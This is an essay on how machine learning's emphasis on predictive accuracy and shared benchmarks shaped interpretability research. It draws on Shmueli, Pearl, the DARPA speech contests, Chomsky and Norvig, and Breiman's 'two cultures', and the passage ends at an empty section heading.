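# How machine learning's focus on prediction shaped interpretability research

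## Explaining and predicting as two aims for a model

Interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained machine learning model produces its outputs. Such a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an algorithm sets using data. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's language systems, can have billions of parameters. Someone with access to the network can read them all and still not know why it gives a particular answer.

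Interpretability research grew up mostly inside machine learning, where researchers judge a model by how well it predicts data it has not seen. Statistics has an older tradition of building models to explain how data come about. Did researchers who had learned to judge models by prediction judge explanations the same way, and if so, what problems did that cause? It is plausible that they did, but this has to be shown case by case, using a few ideas from statistics and the theory of causation.

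### Two ways of working

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the two aims with two decisions. A policymaker facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worth the money only if dancing causes rain. Another policymaker sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. That decision requires only a decent forecast, since carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather.

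*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) formalised this kind of contrast for working statisticians. It defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as using statistical models or algorithms to predict new or future observations. An explanatory modeller starts with a theory about abstract constructs such as trust or poverty, chooses measurable variables to represent them, and fits a function whose form must reflect the theory. A predictive modeller is interested in the measurable variables themselves and can use any function that predicts well.

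Research on eBay auctions shows how differently researchers build models to explain and to predict. In an explanatory study that Shmueli uses as an example, Lucking-Reiley and colleagues fitted equations relating the final prices of 461 coin auctions to the coin's book value, the minimum bid, the length of the auction, the seller's ratings and other variables. They left out the number of bidders, although it probably affects the price, because the bidders' own choices determine it. They kept variables with statistically insignificant coefficients because the theory called for them. Someone forecasting the price of an auction that is still running would include the number of bidders so far because it helps predict the price.

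Explanatory and predictive modellers also test their models differently. Explanatory modellers usually measure the strength of a relationship on the same data they used to estimate it. Predictive modellers rely on held-out testing, in which they set aside part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and score its predictions on the part they set aside. They do this because a flexible enough model can overfit, matching chance patterns in the data it was fitted to, and only new data will reveal this.

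Held-out testing assumes that the test data are statistically equivalent to the new data that matter, as Kass (2021) points out in *The Two Cultures*. Kass accepts this assumption for many problems in business, technology and policy, but calls it "staggeringly strange" in most scientific settings, where lasting results are those that hold across different but related situations. In neuroscience, those situations can involve other recording devices or even other species.

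The explanatory tradition has its own weaknesses. According to Shmueli, social scientists mostly test causal theories by running regressions on observational data. These regressions measure association, so the causal interpretation has to come from the theory. Researchers also rarely checked their predictions. Shmueli and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers published in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006. They found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, of which only seven did proper predictive modelling or testing.

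### Why a false model can predict better

Part of the difference between the two aims is arithmetic. Take a new outcome Y at some input x, and a function f̂ that a modeller has estimated from a sample. Shmueli uses a standard breakdown of the expected squared error:

expected prediction error = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂(x))

Var(Y) is noise, the scatter of outcomes around their true average at x, and no model can remove it. Bias is the gap between that true average and the average prediction the procedure would give over many samples. Var(f̂(x)), the estimation variance, measures how much the prediction would vary from one sample to the next. An explanatory modeller wants zero bias, because a biased function misstates the theory. A predictive modeller wants the smallest total error, and will accept some bias if it brings a larger drop in variance.

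A small example shows the trade. Suppose that x1 and x2 both really cause Y, and that the truth is

Y = b1·x1 + b2·x2 + noise

Suppose the two predictors are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance 1. The noise variance is 1, the sample has 100 observations, and b2 is 0.05, a weak but real effect. The modeller fits the coefficients by least squares, which minimises the squared errors in the sample. Averaged over the sample's x values, each coefficient in the model then adds the noise variance divided by the sample size, 1/100 = 0.01, to the estimation variance. The true model has two coefficients, so its estimation variance is 0.02. Dropping x2 halves this to 0.01, but every prediction then omits the term 0.05·x2, whose square averages 0.05² = 0.0025.

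| Model | Noise | Squared bias | Estimation variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 (true) | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| x1 alone (false) | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 1.0125 |

The false model has a very slightly lower expected error, so a modeller who always chooses on that basis will leave out x2, even though it is a real cause of Y. Anyone who then reads the choice as a finding about the world will conclude that x2 has no effect on Y.

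Shmueli also gives a general condition for when this happens. In the present set-up, the noise variance must exceed n·b2², where n is the sample size. Here the noise variance is 1 and n·b2² is 0.25. At 100 observations, the break-even effect, where the two models predict equally well, is 0.1. With an effect of 0.05, the true model needs 400 observations to catch up. Correlation between the predictors puts the true model at a greater disadvantage. If x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the break-even effect at 100 observations would rise to about 0.23, because x1 would already contain most of the information in x2.

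A significance test would usually miss x2 as well, since the standard error of its coefficient is 0.1, twice the size of the effect. But explanatory modellers can keep a variable for other reasons. Medical researchers, for example, often keep smoking in their models of health conditions whether or not it is significant in their sample.

Machine learning datasets are often so large that one weak variable adds almost nothing to the variance, so this difference between explaining and predicting matters less as datasets grow. The two aims also differ over causation, and more data of the same kind does not remove that difference.

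### Three kinds of causal question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about causes into a three-level hierarchy, often pictured as a ladder. The example of taking an aspirin for a headache shows how the levels differ.

- **Association:** do people who take aspirin recover within the hour more often than people who don't? Watching is enough to find out.
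- **Intervention:** if someone takes an aspirin, will the headache go? Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody makes x happen, to keep it apart from P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happened anyway.
- **Counterfactual:** the headache has gone, but was it the aspirin? That depends on what would have happened to the same person, on the same afternoon, without the tablet.

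Evidence from a lower rung cannot by itself answer a question on a higher one. Suppose, for example, that half of all headaches are mild and half are severe. Without treatment, 60% of the mild ones and 20% of the severe ones clear within an hour, and aspirin raises both rates by 20 percentage points. People take aspirin mainly when the pain is severe, so 80% of severe sufferers take it and only 20% of mild sufferers do. A survey would then find that 48% of those who took aspirin recovered within the hour, compared with 52% of those who didn't. These are the right figures for predicting who will recover, and a held-out test on the same population would confirm them. But they wrongly suggest that aspirin slightly lowers the chance of recovery, when it raises it by 20 percentage points.

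A trial that assigned the tablets at random would recover the 20 points. It would still not show how any one patient who took the drug would have done without it, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug at the same time.

The restriction applies to the evidence, however sophisticated the algorithm that learns from it. Pearl put deep learning on the rung of association because it optimises some property of observed data, but other machine learning methods can go higher. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) keeps Pearl's hierarchy and places multi-armed bandits, which learn by repeatedly choosing an option and observing the result, on the rung of intervention.

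Defining the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, helps to catch mistakes like the one in the survey. For aspirin, the estimand might be the share of headaches that would clear if everyone took a tablet, minus the share that would clear if nobody did. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, asks researchers to state this quantity in terms that exist outside any statistical model. Otherwise the choice of method can change the question without anyone noticing. Similarly, *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) recommends teaching students to ask first what quantity would answer the question if they knew the relevant population distribution, and only then how to estimate it.

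Identifiability concerns whether the available kind of evidence, in any amount, can single out one answer. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which applies Pearl's ladder to claims about language models, explains it through equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish. If the aspirin survey recorded how bad each headache was, an analyst could compare takers with abstainers within each severity group, average the two differences weighted by group size, and get the correct effect of 20 percentage points. Without that record the effect is not identifiable, because the figures of 48% and 52% are consistent with aspirin helping, doing nothing or doing harm. A million more respondents would only make the two percentages more precise. Adjusting for severity also requires assuming that nothing else affects both who takes a tablet and who recovers.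 Pearl notes that in a set-up like this one the data can neither refute nor corroborate that assumption.

Researchers still dispute how far prediction can stand in for explanation. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) finds the substitution safe only when the candidate models are sufficiently consistent with the true causal structure, so researchers need causal knowledge from another source before they compare the models' predictions. Polson, Sokolov and Soyer (2026), in *Everything Is Prediction*, view the substitution more favourably. They argue that the two cultures of modelling that the statistician Leo Breiman contrasted in 2001 share a target, the probability distribution of the next observation, and differ only in how they compute it. But like Pearl, they accept that held-out accuracy, however high, cannot turn p(y | x) into p(y | do(x)), and that two different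 mechanisms can yield the same forecasts.

Shmueli treats explanatory and predictive power as two dimensions on which every model can be placed. She also considers prediction useful to science because a good predictive model shows roughly how predictable a phenomenon is. If an explanatory model predicts much worse than that, it is probably missing something.

### Explaining the world and explaining the model

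Interpretability research often studies the model itself rather than things in the world, such as prices or headaches. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish scientific inference, in which a researcher studies a model to learn about the phenomenon behind the data, from model audit, in which the researcher wants to learn about the model. They criticize the research for often conflating the two goals.

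One example uses grades from Portuguese schools. A linear model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade as 10.46 plus 0.77 for every point the pupil's Portuguese grade is above average. Both numbers represent something outside the model: 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade of a pupil who is average in Portuguese, and 0.77 is the strength of the association. A small neural network given all the recorded attributes cuts the mean squared error on the test set from 16.0 to 8.9, but its individual weights don't correspond to anything identifiable about pupils. Similarly, a single unit in an image network may respond to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

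Someone who interprets the linear model's coefficient of 0.77 learns about the model and, if its assumptions hold, about the pupils at the same time. With the network, these are separate tasks, because an explanation can describe the model correctly and still be wrong about the world. For example, a network trained on the aspirin survey without the severity column would learn that aspirin goes with slightly worse odds of recovery. A faithful explanation of that network would have to include this association, and a doctor who took it as the drug's effect would be misled. Freiesleben and colleagues think scientists can still learn about phenomena from such models by analyzing the model as a whole instead of its parts, but without further assumptions they learn only about associations.

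The evidence about the model itself is far better. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains a neural network by its internal components and how they interact. Its aim, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is "to understand the computational mechanisms underlying neural networks' capabilities". Researchers in this branch know every weight in advance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these researchers' observations are exact, their experiments are perfectly reproducible, and they can intervene on the network at any point. The first advantage listed in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a note on why artificial networks are easier to study than brains, is that a researcher can record the response of every neuron to as many stimuli as they like, with no lab work.

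A researcher can give a network the same input twice, change one internal number the second time, and compare the outputs. Few sciences can do anything close to this. A doctor, for example, cannot treat a headache and also see how the same headache would have gone untreated. Interpretability researchers therefore have less justification than researchers in sociology or medicine for basing a causal claim on association.

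Access to a network's internals does not tell a researcher what to change, though. In the aspirin case everyone can identify the tablet, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the variables that matter in a network are generally neither neurons nor parameters, and that researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. An explanation can also match a network's outputs and still be wrong, since two procedures can give the same answers by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's own. A researcher who checks only the outputs is testing how well the explanation predicts the network, just as machine learning tests how well a network predicts the world.

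## Shared test sets and the rise of prediction scores

In the 1960s, researchers working on speech and translation argued mostly about theories of language and had no agreed way to tell whether their programs were improving. By the 1990s, machine learning researchers usually cited a method's prediction score on held-out data as evidence that it worked. American research funders contributed a lot to this change.

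### From Pierce's letter to the speech contests

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by Bell Labs executive John Pierce, gave the US National Academy of Sciences a pessimistic report on machine translation. Three years later, in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, Pierce criticized speech recognition much more harshly. He compared its attraction for funders to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea". In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a sociological history of AI research, Koch and Peterson (2024) conclude that his criticism largely eliminated interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s.

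According to the statistician Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), Pierce thought that the glamour of theories, including those derived from Noam Chomsky's linguistics, had distracted researchers from how well their programs translated. AI in general had a similar problem. DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave large grants to a few leading laboratories with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the results, and a history that DARPA commissioned describes them judging researchers' work by the speakers' body language and nervousness.

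In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Researchers would run their programs on speech recordings the programs had never processed, and whoever transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant. Every entrant had to share their methods. Charles Wayne, another programme manager, organised the first contest in 1987, between two systems. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a program built from hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a sequence of unobserved states and learns the probabilities from recordings. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won easily.

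According to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, theory-minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The scoring was crude because it ignored a word's meaning and its importance in the sentence. But Koch and Peterson point out that it settled a dispute that years of argument had failed to settle.

At IBM, Frederick Jelinek's group was making similar progress on translation. It had a digital copy of the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, the group's approach was to look for the English sentence e with the highest value of

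P(e) × P(f | e)

The first term is the probability that someone would write the English sentence e, which researchers can estimate from English text. The second is the probability that the French sentence f would be its translation, which they can estimate from the paired sentences. Neither estimate requires hand-written rules of French grammar. By the late 1980s DARPA was also running its translation research as a contest, and it hired NIST, the government's standards institute, to keep the test data and do the scoring.

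### How the common task method works

The linguist Mark Liberman called this arrangement the common task framework. Donoho, who follows Liberman's account closely, describes three ingredients:

1. An organiser publishes training data, in which each example comes with measurements and the correct answer.
2. Competitors all take on the same task, which is to find a rule that predicts the answer from the measurements.
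3. A referee runs each competitor's rule on test data that no competitor has seen, and reports the score automatically.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also counts a public leaderboard that ranks the entries as part of the setup. Researchers usually call the whole setup a benchmark. MNIST, one of the best-known benchmarks, tests how well a program identifies handwritten digits. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If a program gets 98% of the test images right, the standard error of its score is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points, so a lead of half a percentage point over a rival is unlikely to be luck.

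Shared test sets made claims very easy to check, because a referee could count a program's errors without understanding the program or trusting its author. Strangers could therefore compete on equal terms, and newcomers could start by downloading and adjusting someone else's scripts. Small gains also became visible. In Liberman's experience, error rates on a shared task fell by a fixed percentage each year until they levelled off, and a 1% change could be a reason to celebrate.

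Donoho calls the combination of the common task method with the aim of prediction the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He observes that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used the method systematically. This suggests that the method helped, but fields with plentiful data and clear right answers would have been easier for machine learning anyway, and contests are also easiest to organise in those fields.

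Scoring models on a shared test set requires known correct answers. Researchers can score a digit classifier because people have already labelled the digits, but nobody has a comparable list of correct explanations for why a network classified a particular image as a 7. To hold a similar contest, interpretability researchers would first have to find or build networks whose workings they already knew, as some later did.

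### Repositories, prizes and ImageNet

Outside DARPA's programmes, researchers stopped using an independent evaluator. In the late 1980s David Aha, then a graduate student, created the UCI machine learning repository, which let anyone download datasets over the internet. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers ran their own held-out tests on these datasets and ranked their models by the results. The test data was now public, so researchers had to be trusted not to fit their models to it.

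Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, note that machine learning researchers don't collect datasets to test a specific hypothesis. A collection of digits or loan applications instead became important because many people reported scores on it.

In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings with 10% less error than its own system. It released about 100 million past ratings and withheld others to score the entries. A team that included the AT&T statistician Bob Bell won in 2009. Donoho argues that a prediction rule that wins such a contest is essentially ready to use, but he admits that Netflix never implemented the winning algorithm.

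The ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, had a larger effect on research. Entrants trained programs on more than a million labelled images to name the objects in photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than 10 percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design closely resembled that of LeNet, a network from 1989. Its main novelty was its training on graphics chips, which let its builders increase the number of parameters from about 10,000 to 60 million.

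Many researchers distrusted neural networks until AlexNet's score on ImageNet changed their minds. AlexNet's builders did not have to explain how it recognised images to persuade them. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks like ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept neural networks, or might still not have accepted them.

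### Evidence that accuracy crowded out other aims

Koch and Peterson make the most detailed case that this way of working narrowed the field. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including DARPA and NIST staff who had introduced the contests. To estimate how fast researchers were publishing on each of five approaches to AI, they also searched for associated keywords in 90,000 papers published at 14 AI venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks began growing rapidly in 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly level and so became a smaller share of a fast-growing field.

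They call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a research community organised around one kind of model and one measure of success. They attribute it to career incentives. If researchers need the best score yet to get published, their safest project is a small change to whatever model holds the record. Since the record-holders were ever larger neural networks, the field's models became more accurate but harder for people to understand.

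The publication counts show when the shift happened, but they cannot separate the effect of benchmarks from the other causes Koch and Peterson describe, such as graphics chips, larger datasets and money from technology companies. Their history also counts against a simple version of the thesis, because benchmarks and readable models coexisted for about 25 years after the first speech contest. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular, partly because people could follow their reasoning. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for papers with theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Many papers included learning curves, which show how accuracy improves with the number of training examples, while later papers would include only a table of final scores.

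*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes the use of benchmarks and the rise of opaque models as reinforcing each other. Large networks did best on benchmarks, and their opacity made it harder for other researchers to judge them in any other way. If this is right, researchers relied on scores partly because neural networks were hard to explain.

The preference for prediction is older than DARPA's contests. In *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)* (2018), the historian Matthew Jones traces it through computational statistics and pattern recognition from the 1950s onwards. He calls this outlook "data positivism".

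A second kind of evidence comes from what researchers write about their own work. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every sentence that presented a property of the research as desirable. This produced more than 3,500 annotated sentences and a list of 59 values.

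| Value | Share of papers that appealed to it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Performance and generalization overlap, because the papers usually treated a model as generalizing when it performed well on several datasets or tasks. Words such as "progress" and "improvement" often just meant higher accuracy. Most of the papers (68%) did not mention any societal need the work might serve.

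Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of their decisions about individual sentences, but only moderately on which values a given paper contained (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed much better on which values were most common overall, so the ranking is more reliable than the label on any single paper. The sample consists of highly cited papers, which suits a study of what the community rewards but provides little evidence about ordinary work. A paper can also emphasize its accuracy without neglecting explanation. Birhane and colleagues found papers that were justified by what researchers would learn from them, for example about how pre-training affects a model's performance.

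The same preference may be spreading to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015 deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole in the health, life, physical and social sciences, while linear and logistic regression have stagnated or lost ground. Logistic regression remains strong in medicine. However, these figures don't show what researchers used each technique for, and a researcher can use logistic regression purely to forecast.

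### Chomsky and Norvig on what counts as success

Chomsky made the best-known argument that the new standard left out explanation. At an MIT symposium in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about the success of statistical models of language. Chomsky answered that the field had adopted a notion of success that was new in the history of science: "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data." He had long argued that science looks for explanatory principles, and he compared merely accumulating observations to collecting butterflies.

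Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who had switched to statistical models after about 14 years of working with logical rules, wrote a long reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agrees that engineering success is not the sole goal of science, but regards it as evidence that a model has got something right. He also thinks Chomsky's technical objections apply only to the simplest statistical models. One objection concerns sentences such as "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment", in which the verb has to agree with a subject several words earlier. If there are enough "evers", a model that uses only the last few words has no information about the subject. Norvig accepts this, but points out that probabilistic models built on grammatical trees do not have the problem.

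Norvig also tested Chomsky's example "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Chomsky had argued in 1957 that neither this sentence nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in a speaker's experience, although only the first is grammatical. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira later trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it assigned the grammatical version a probability 200,000 times higher than the reversed one. Norvig got a ratio of about 10,000 with a cruder model, which he trained only on books published before 1955 so that they could not contain Chomsky's sentence.

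These results refute the claim that statistics cannot distinguish the two sentences, but they do not show that English speakers distinguish them the way the model does, which was Chomsky's other concern. Norvig sees the main disagreement as between accurate description and insight, and he concedes that it is possible to have one without the other. In his counts from a trillion words of text, "I before E" gives the right order 79% of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers that to 75%. A large table of letter sequences would do far better than either rule but would give no concise insight into how English spelling works.

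Another of Norvig's examples matters more for interpretability. He considers how many handshakes there are if each of n Supreme Court justices shakes hands with all the others. Someone could multiply n by n − 1 and halve the result, add up each justice's handshakes with more junior colleagues, or look up the answer in a table for n from 0 to 9. Norvig regards these as three descriptions of the same theory because they give the same number for every possible court. He grants that the first two would be more useful if Congress added a tenth justice.

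For someone studying a trained network, the three are different theories. A network that had memorised the table and one that did the multiplication would have identical scores on courts of up to nine justices, but might give different answers for ten. Norvig suggests learning from a model with billions of parameters by looking at where it succeeds and fails, and at how its performance changes with more data. This can reveal a great deal, but it examines only the model's outputs.

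Liberman, the linguist who had named the common task framework, mostly sided with Norvig in *Straw men and Bee Science* on Language Log. Norvig thought Chomsky was really objecting to the culture of modelling that Leo Breiman had defended in 2001.

### Why benchmarks worked, and where they stand in 2026

In theory, repeated use should have made public test sets unreliable long ago. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team changes its model in response to a test score, the model depends on the test data, and its test score no longer measures performance on new data.

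Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 100 people submit random guesses. Their scores will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so the best will probably get about 54%. Someone who can see all the scores can do better by reversing every set of answers that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all 100 sets. The result will score about 60% on this test, but still 50% on new questions.

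Machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Despite this reuse, models that do better on CIFAR-10 largely also do better on ImageNet, and the ranking on ImageNet carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

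The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models. This is much narrower than what people often take from a score, because someone who knows that one network reliably beats another still doesn't know how accurate the better one will be on other data, let alone how it works.

Language models have made even the rankings less dependable. Developers train them on web text that may include the test questions or something close to them, so a weaker model can rank higher because it was trained on more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. On benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can also change the order of the top models.

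Companies still use benchmark scores to announce progress. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that developers choose to highlight, and argues that developers use them more as a flexible way to tell a story about progress than as standard measurements. Many of these benchmarks mostly test science and mathematics, although their creators say they measure knowledge or reasoning in general.

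SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming ability, shows how a benchmark can stop being useful. It contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model passes a problem if its code change passes a set of tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), such as tests that required a function to have a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI had picked these problems because they were hard for a model, so flaws are probably less common in the rest of the set. But the best models at the time were failing only about 95 of the 500 problems, so the 82 flawed ones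 could account for most of those failures.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and called for more privately written tests.

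## Breiman's 2001 attack on statistical modelling

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, thought statisticians should judge their models as machine learning researchers did, by how well they predicted. He made his case in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), which *Statistical Science* printed with comments from four other statisticians and his reply. He also argued that the models that predict best are the best source of information about how the data came about. If he was right, researchers could use prediction scores to decide which explanations to trust.

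### From consulting to the two cultures

Breiman spent seven years as an academic probabilist, then resigned and worked for 13 years as a freelance consultant before joining Berkeley's statistics department in 1980. Many of his clients wanted predictions. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he tried to forecast dangerous ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. He had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. He fitted large linear regressions to the first five years and tested them on the last two. The project failed because the final model raised too many false alarms.

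Another EPA project went better. The agency wanted to know which of thousands of compounds contained chlorine, since many toxic compounds contain it or related elements. A trained chemist could work this out from a compound's mass spectrum, which records the weights of the fragments the compound breaks into, but the agency couldn't afford enough chemists. Breiman had the spectra of 30,000 compounds of known structure. The standard statistical methods were hard to apply because the spectra varied in length, so he designed 1,500 yes-or-no questions that made sense for any spectrum. He used them to build a decision tree, which classifies a case through a series of such questions. The tree was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

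When Breiman described this method to a friend in the Berkeley department, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?" Breiman considered the question typical of what he called the data modelling culture. Statisticians in this culture assume that the data came from a process of a known form, such as a linear equation plus random noise. They estimate the unknown numbers in the equation and then apply a yes-or-no test of whether the model fits. Researchers in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and measure its accuracy on new data.

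Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture, and that the other 2% belonged to the algorithmic culture, as did many people in other fields. Bradley Efron of Stanford, one of the commenters, replied that the prediction culture around there was a lot bigger than 2%.

### The charge against data models

Breiman's main complaint was that the conclusions statisticians drew from their fitted models were "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism." If the model imitates nature badly, those conclusions may be wrong.

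One of Breiman's examples was a study of whether a university paid women less than men. A well-known statistician fitted a linear regression to faculty salaries, using gender and measures of academic performance such as publications and teaching record. The coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that the analysts had concentrated on the model and neglected the problem, including whether the data could answer the question. He didn't say that the conclusion was false.

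Breiman thought statisticians' ways of checking a model's fit were too weak. He simulated data with seven variables and varied the curvature, and the standard tests didn't reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Another check is residual analysis, in which a statistician looks for patterns in the model's errors. William Cleveland, one of its pioneers, admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that the method could not reveal a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions.

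Breiman proposed checking the model more directly, by giving the same case to nature and to the model and seeing how close the two outputs are. In practice this is held-out testing, which Breiman was now using as evidence about a mechanism.

### The Rashomon effect

Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to describe how a class of models often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. He named it after the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but give very different accounts of what happened.

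Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three:

y = 2.1 + 3.8x3 − 0.6x8 + 83.2x12 − 2.1x17 + 3.2x27

y = −8.9 + 4.6x5 + 0.01x6 + 12.0x15 + 17.5x21 + 0.2x22

y = −76.7 + 9.3x2 + 22.0x7 − 13.2x8 + 3.4x11 + 7.2x28

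Only x8 appears more than once. A statistician would report that x12 matters if they happened to pick the first equation, but not if they picked the second.

More flexible models have the same problem. When Breiman removed a random 2% or 3% of the training data and grew a new decision tree, he could get a very different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three variables, from different random starting weights each time. The runs ended at 32 distinct minima, settings of the weights that no small adjustment would improve. Their test errors were about equal, but each gave a different picture of how the variables were related to the outcome.

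Breiman used the effect mainly against data models, because two statisticians' models could both pass the standard tests of fit and still lead to different conclusions. But as he acknowledged, it also occurs when researchers compare models by their error on a test set. They can use that error to rule out bad models, but not to choose between equally accurate ones.

Breiman's partial remedy was to average over many models. In one study of toxic chemicals, researchers repeatedly cut a logistic regression from 15 variables to four and combined the resulting models. The combination was more accurate and more stable than any single four-variable model chosen the usual way.

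### The Occam dilemma

Breiman's preferred method was the random forest, which he had helped to develop. It grows perhaps 100 decision trees, each on a random resample of the data, and considers only a few randomly chosen variables at each split. The trees then vote on the answer, and this averaging makes the model harder to interpret than a single tree. Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten datasets, and the forests had lower test error on all of them. The error fell from 17.1% to 6.2% for handwritten digits, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes.

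People can follow how a single decision tree reaches its prediction. In the late 1970s, Breiman built one to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and presented it to a group of judges. One of its splits separated District N, where cases took longer. On his way out, he heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an F for interpretability, because nobody can trace the votes of 100 trees, but an A+ for prediction.

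Breiman called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, and his advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". Researchers now call the second step post hoc explanation when the model was not designed to be understood.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac, disputed the dilemma in his comment. A scorecard he had built, which added up points for 27 characteristics of a borrower, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman dismissed the company's method as an exception, but Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that it is the norm for data with noisy outcomes.

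In his reply to Hoadley, Breiman argued that interpretability was a secondary goal "that can be finessed". He illustrated this with a story about a computer scientist who picked stocks with large neural networks at a money management company. When asked how he explained the networks to clients, the man said he fitted decision trees to their inputs and outputs and showed clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" he said. Such a tree is now called a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate a more complex one. Breiman didn't discuss how closely the trees matched the networks.

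### The hepatitis patients

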